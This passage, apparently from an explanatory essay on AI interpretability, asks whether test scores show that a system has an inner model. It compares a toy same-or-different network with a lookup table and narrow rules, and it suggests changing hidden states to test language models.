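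Such a mistake suggests that the system relied on a common association between nurses and women instead of working out what the sentence implied. But it doesn't show that the system lacks an inner model of the subject, because people who understand a subject also make mistakes. For example, many people who know what a bank teller is still get the question about Linda wrong.

High scores don't settle the matter either, because an inner model and a large store of special cases can give the same answers. If the items in our same-or-different task can be any digit from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 possible inputs. The original network gets all of them right, and so does a table with 10,000 rows. A system could also get them all right with twenty narrow rules, ten for each pair, such as "if both items in the first pair are 7, the first pair is alike". It would treat a pair as unlike if no rule applied,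 then compare the results for the two pairs.

These three systems get the same scores on any test that uses only digits. The system with narrow rules does well even on combinations of pairs that its programmers never considered. To show that it has no general way of comparing items, we need an input such as 12, 12, 5, 5. It has no rule for 12, so it treats the first pair as unlike and answers "different", while the original network correctly answers "same". A language model learns from so much text that researchers often can't be sure which test questions are new to it in the way that 12 is new to the narrow rules. Chen and colleagues add that a test score becomes weaker evidence of understanding once developers train a system to do well on that test.

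A system with a better inner model can also have a lower score. The damaged network, whose weight from x1 to h1 is 0, gets only 5,500 of the 10,000 inputs right, because it treats the first pair as alike whenever the first digit is larger than the second. A table with 1,000 empty rows and the rest correct gets 9,000 right. But restoring one weight corrects all 4,500 of the network's errors, while the table needs 1,000 new entries. Researchers can look for a similar difference in a language model by changing one hidden state and checking whether the model's answers to many different questions change as they would if they all depended on a single inner model.
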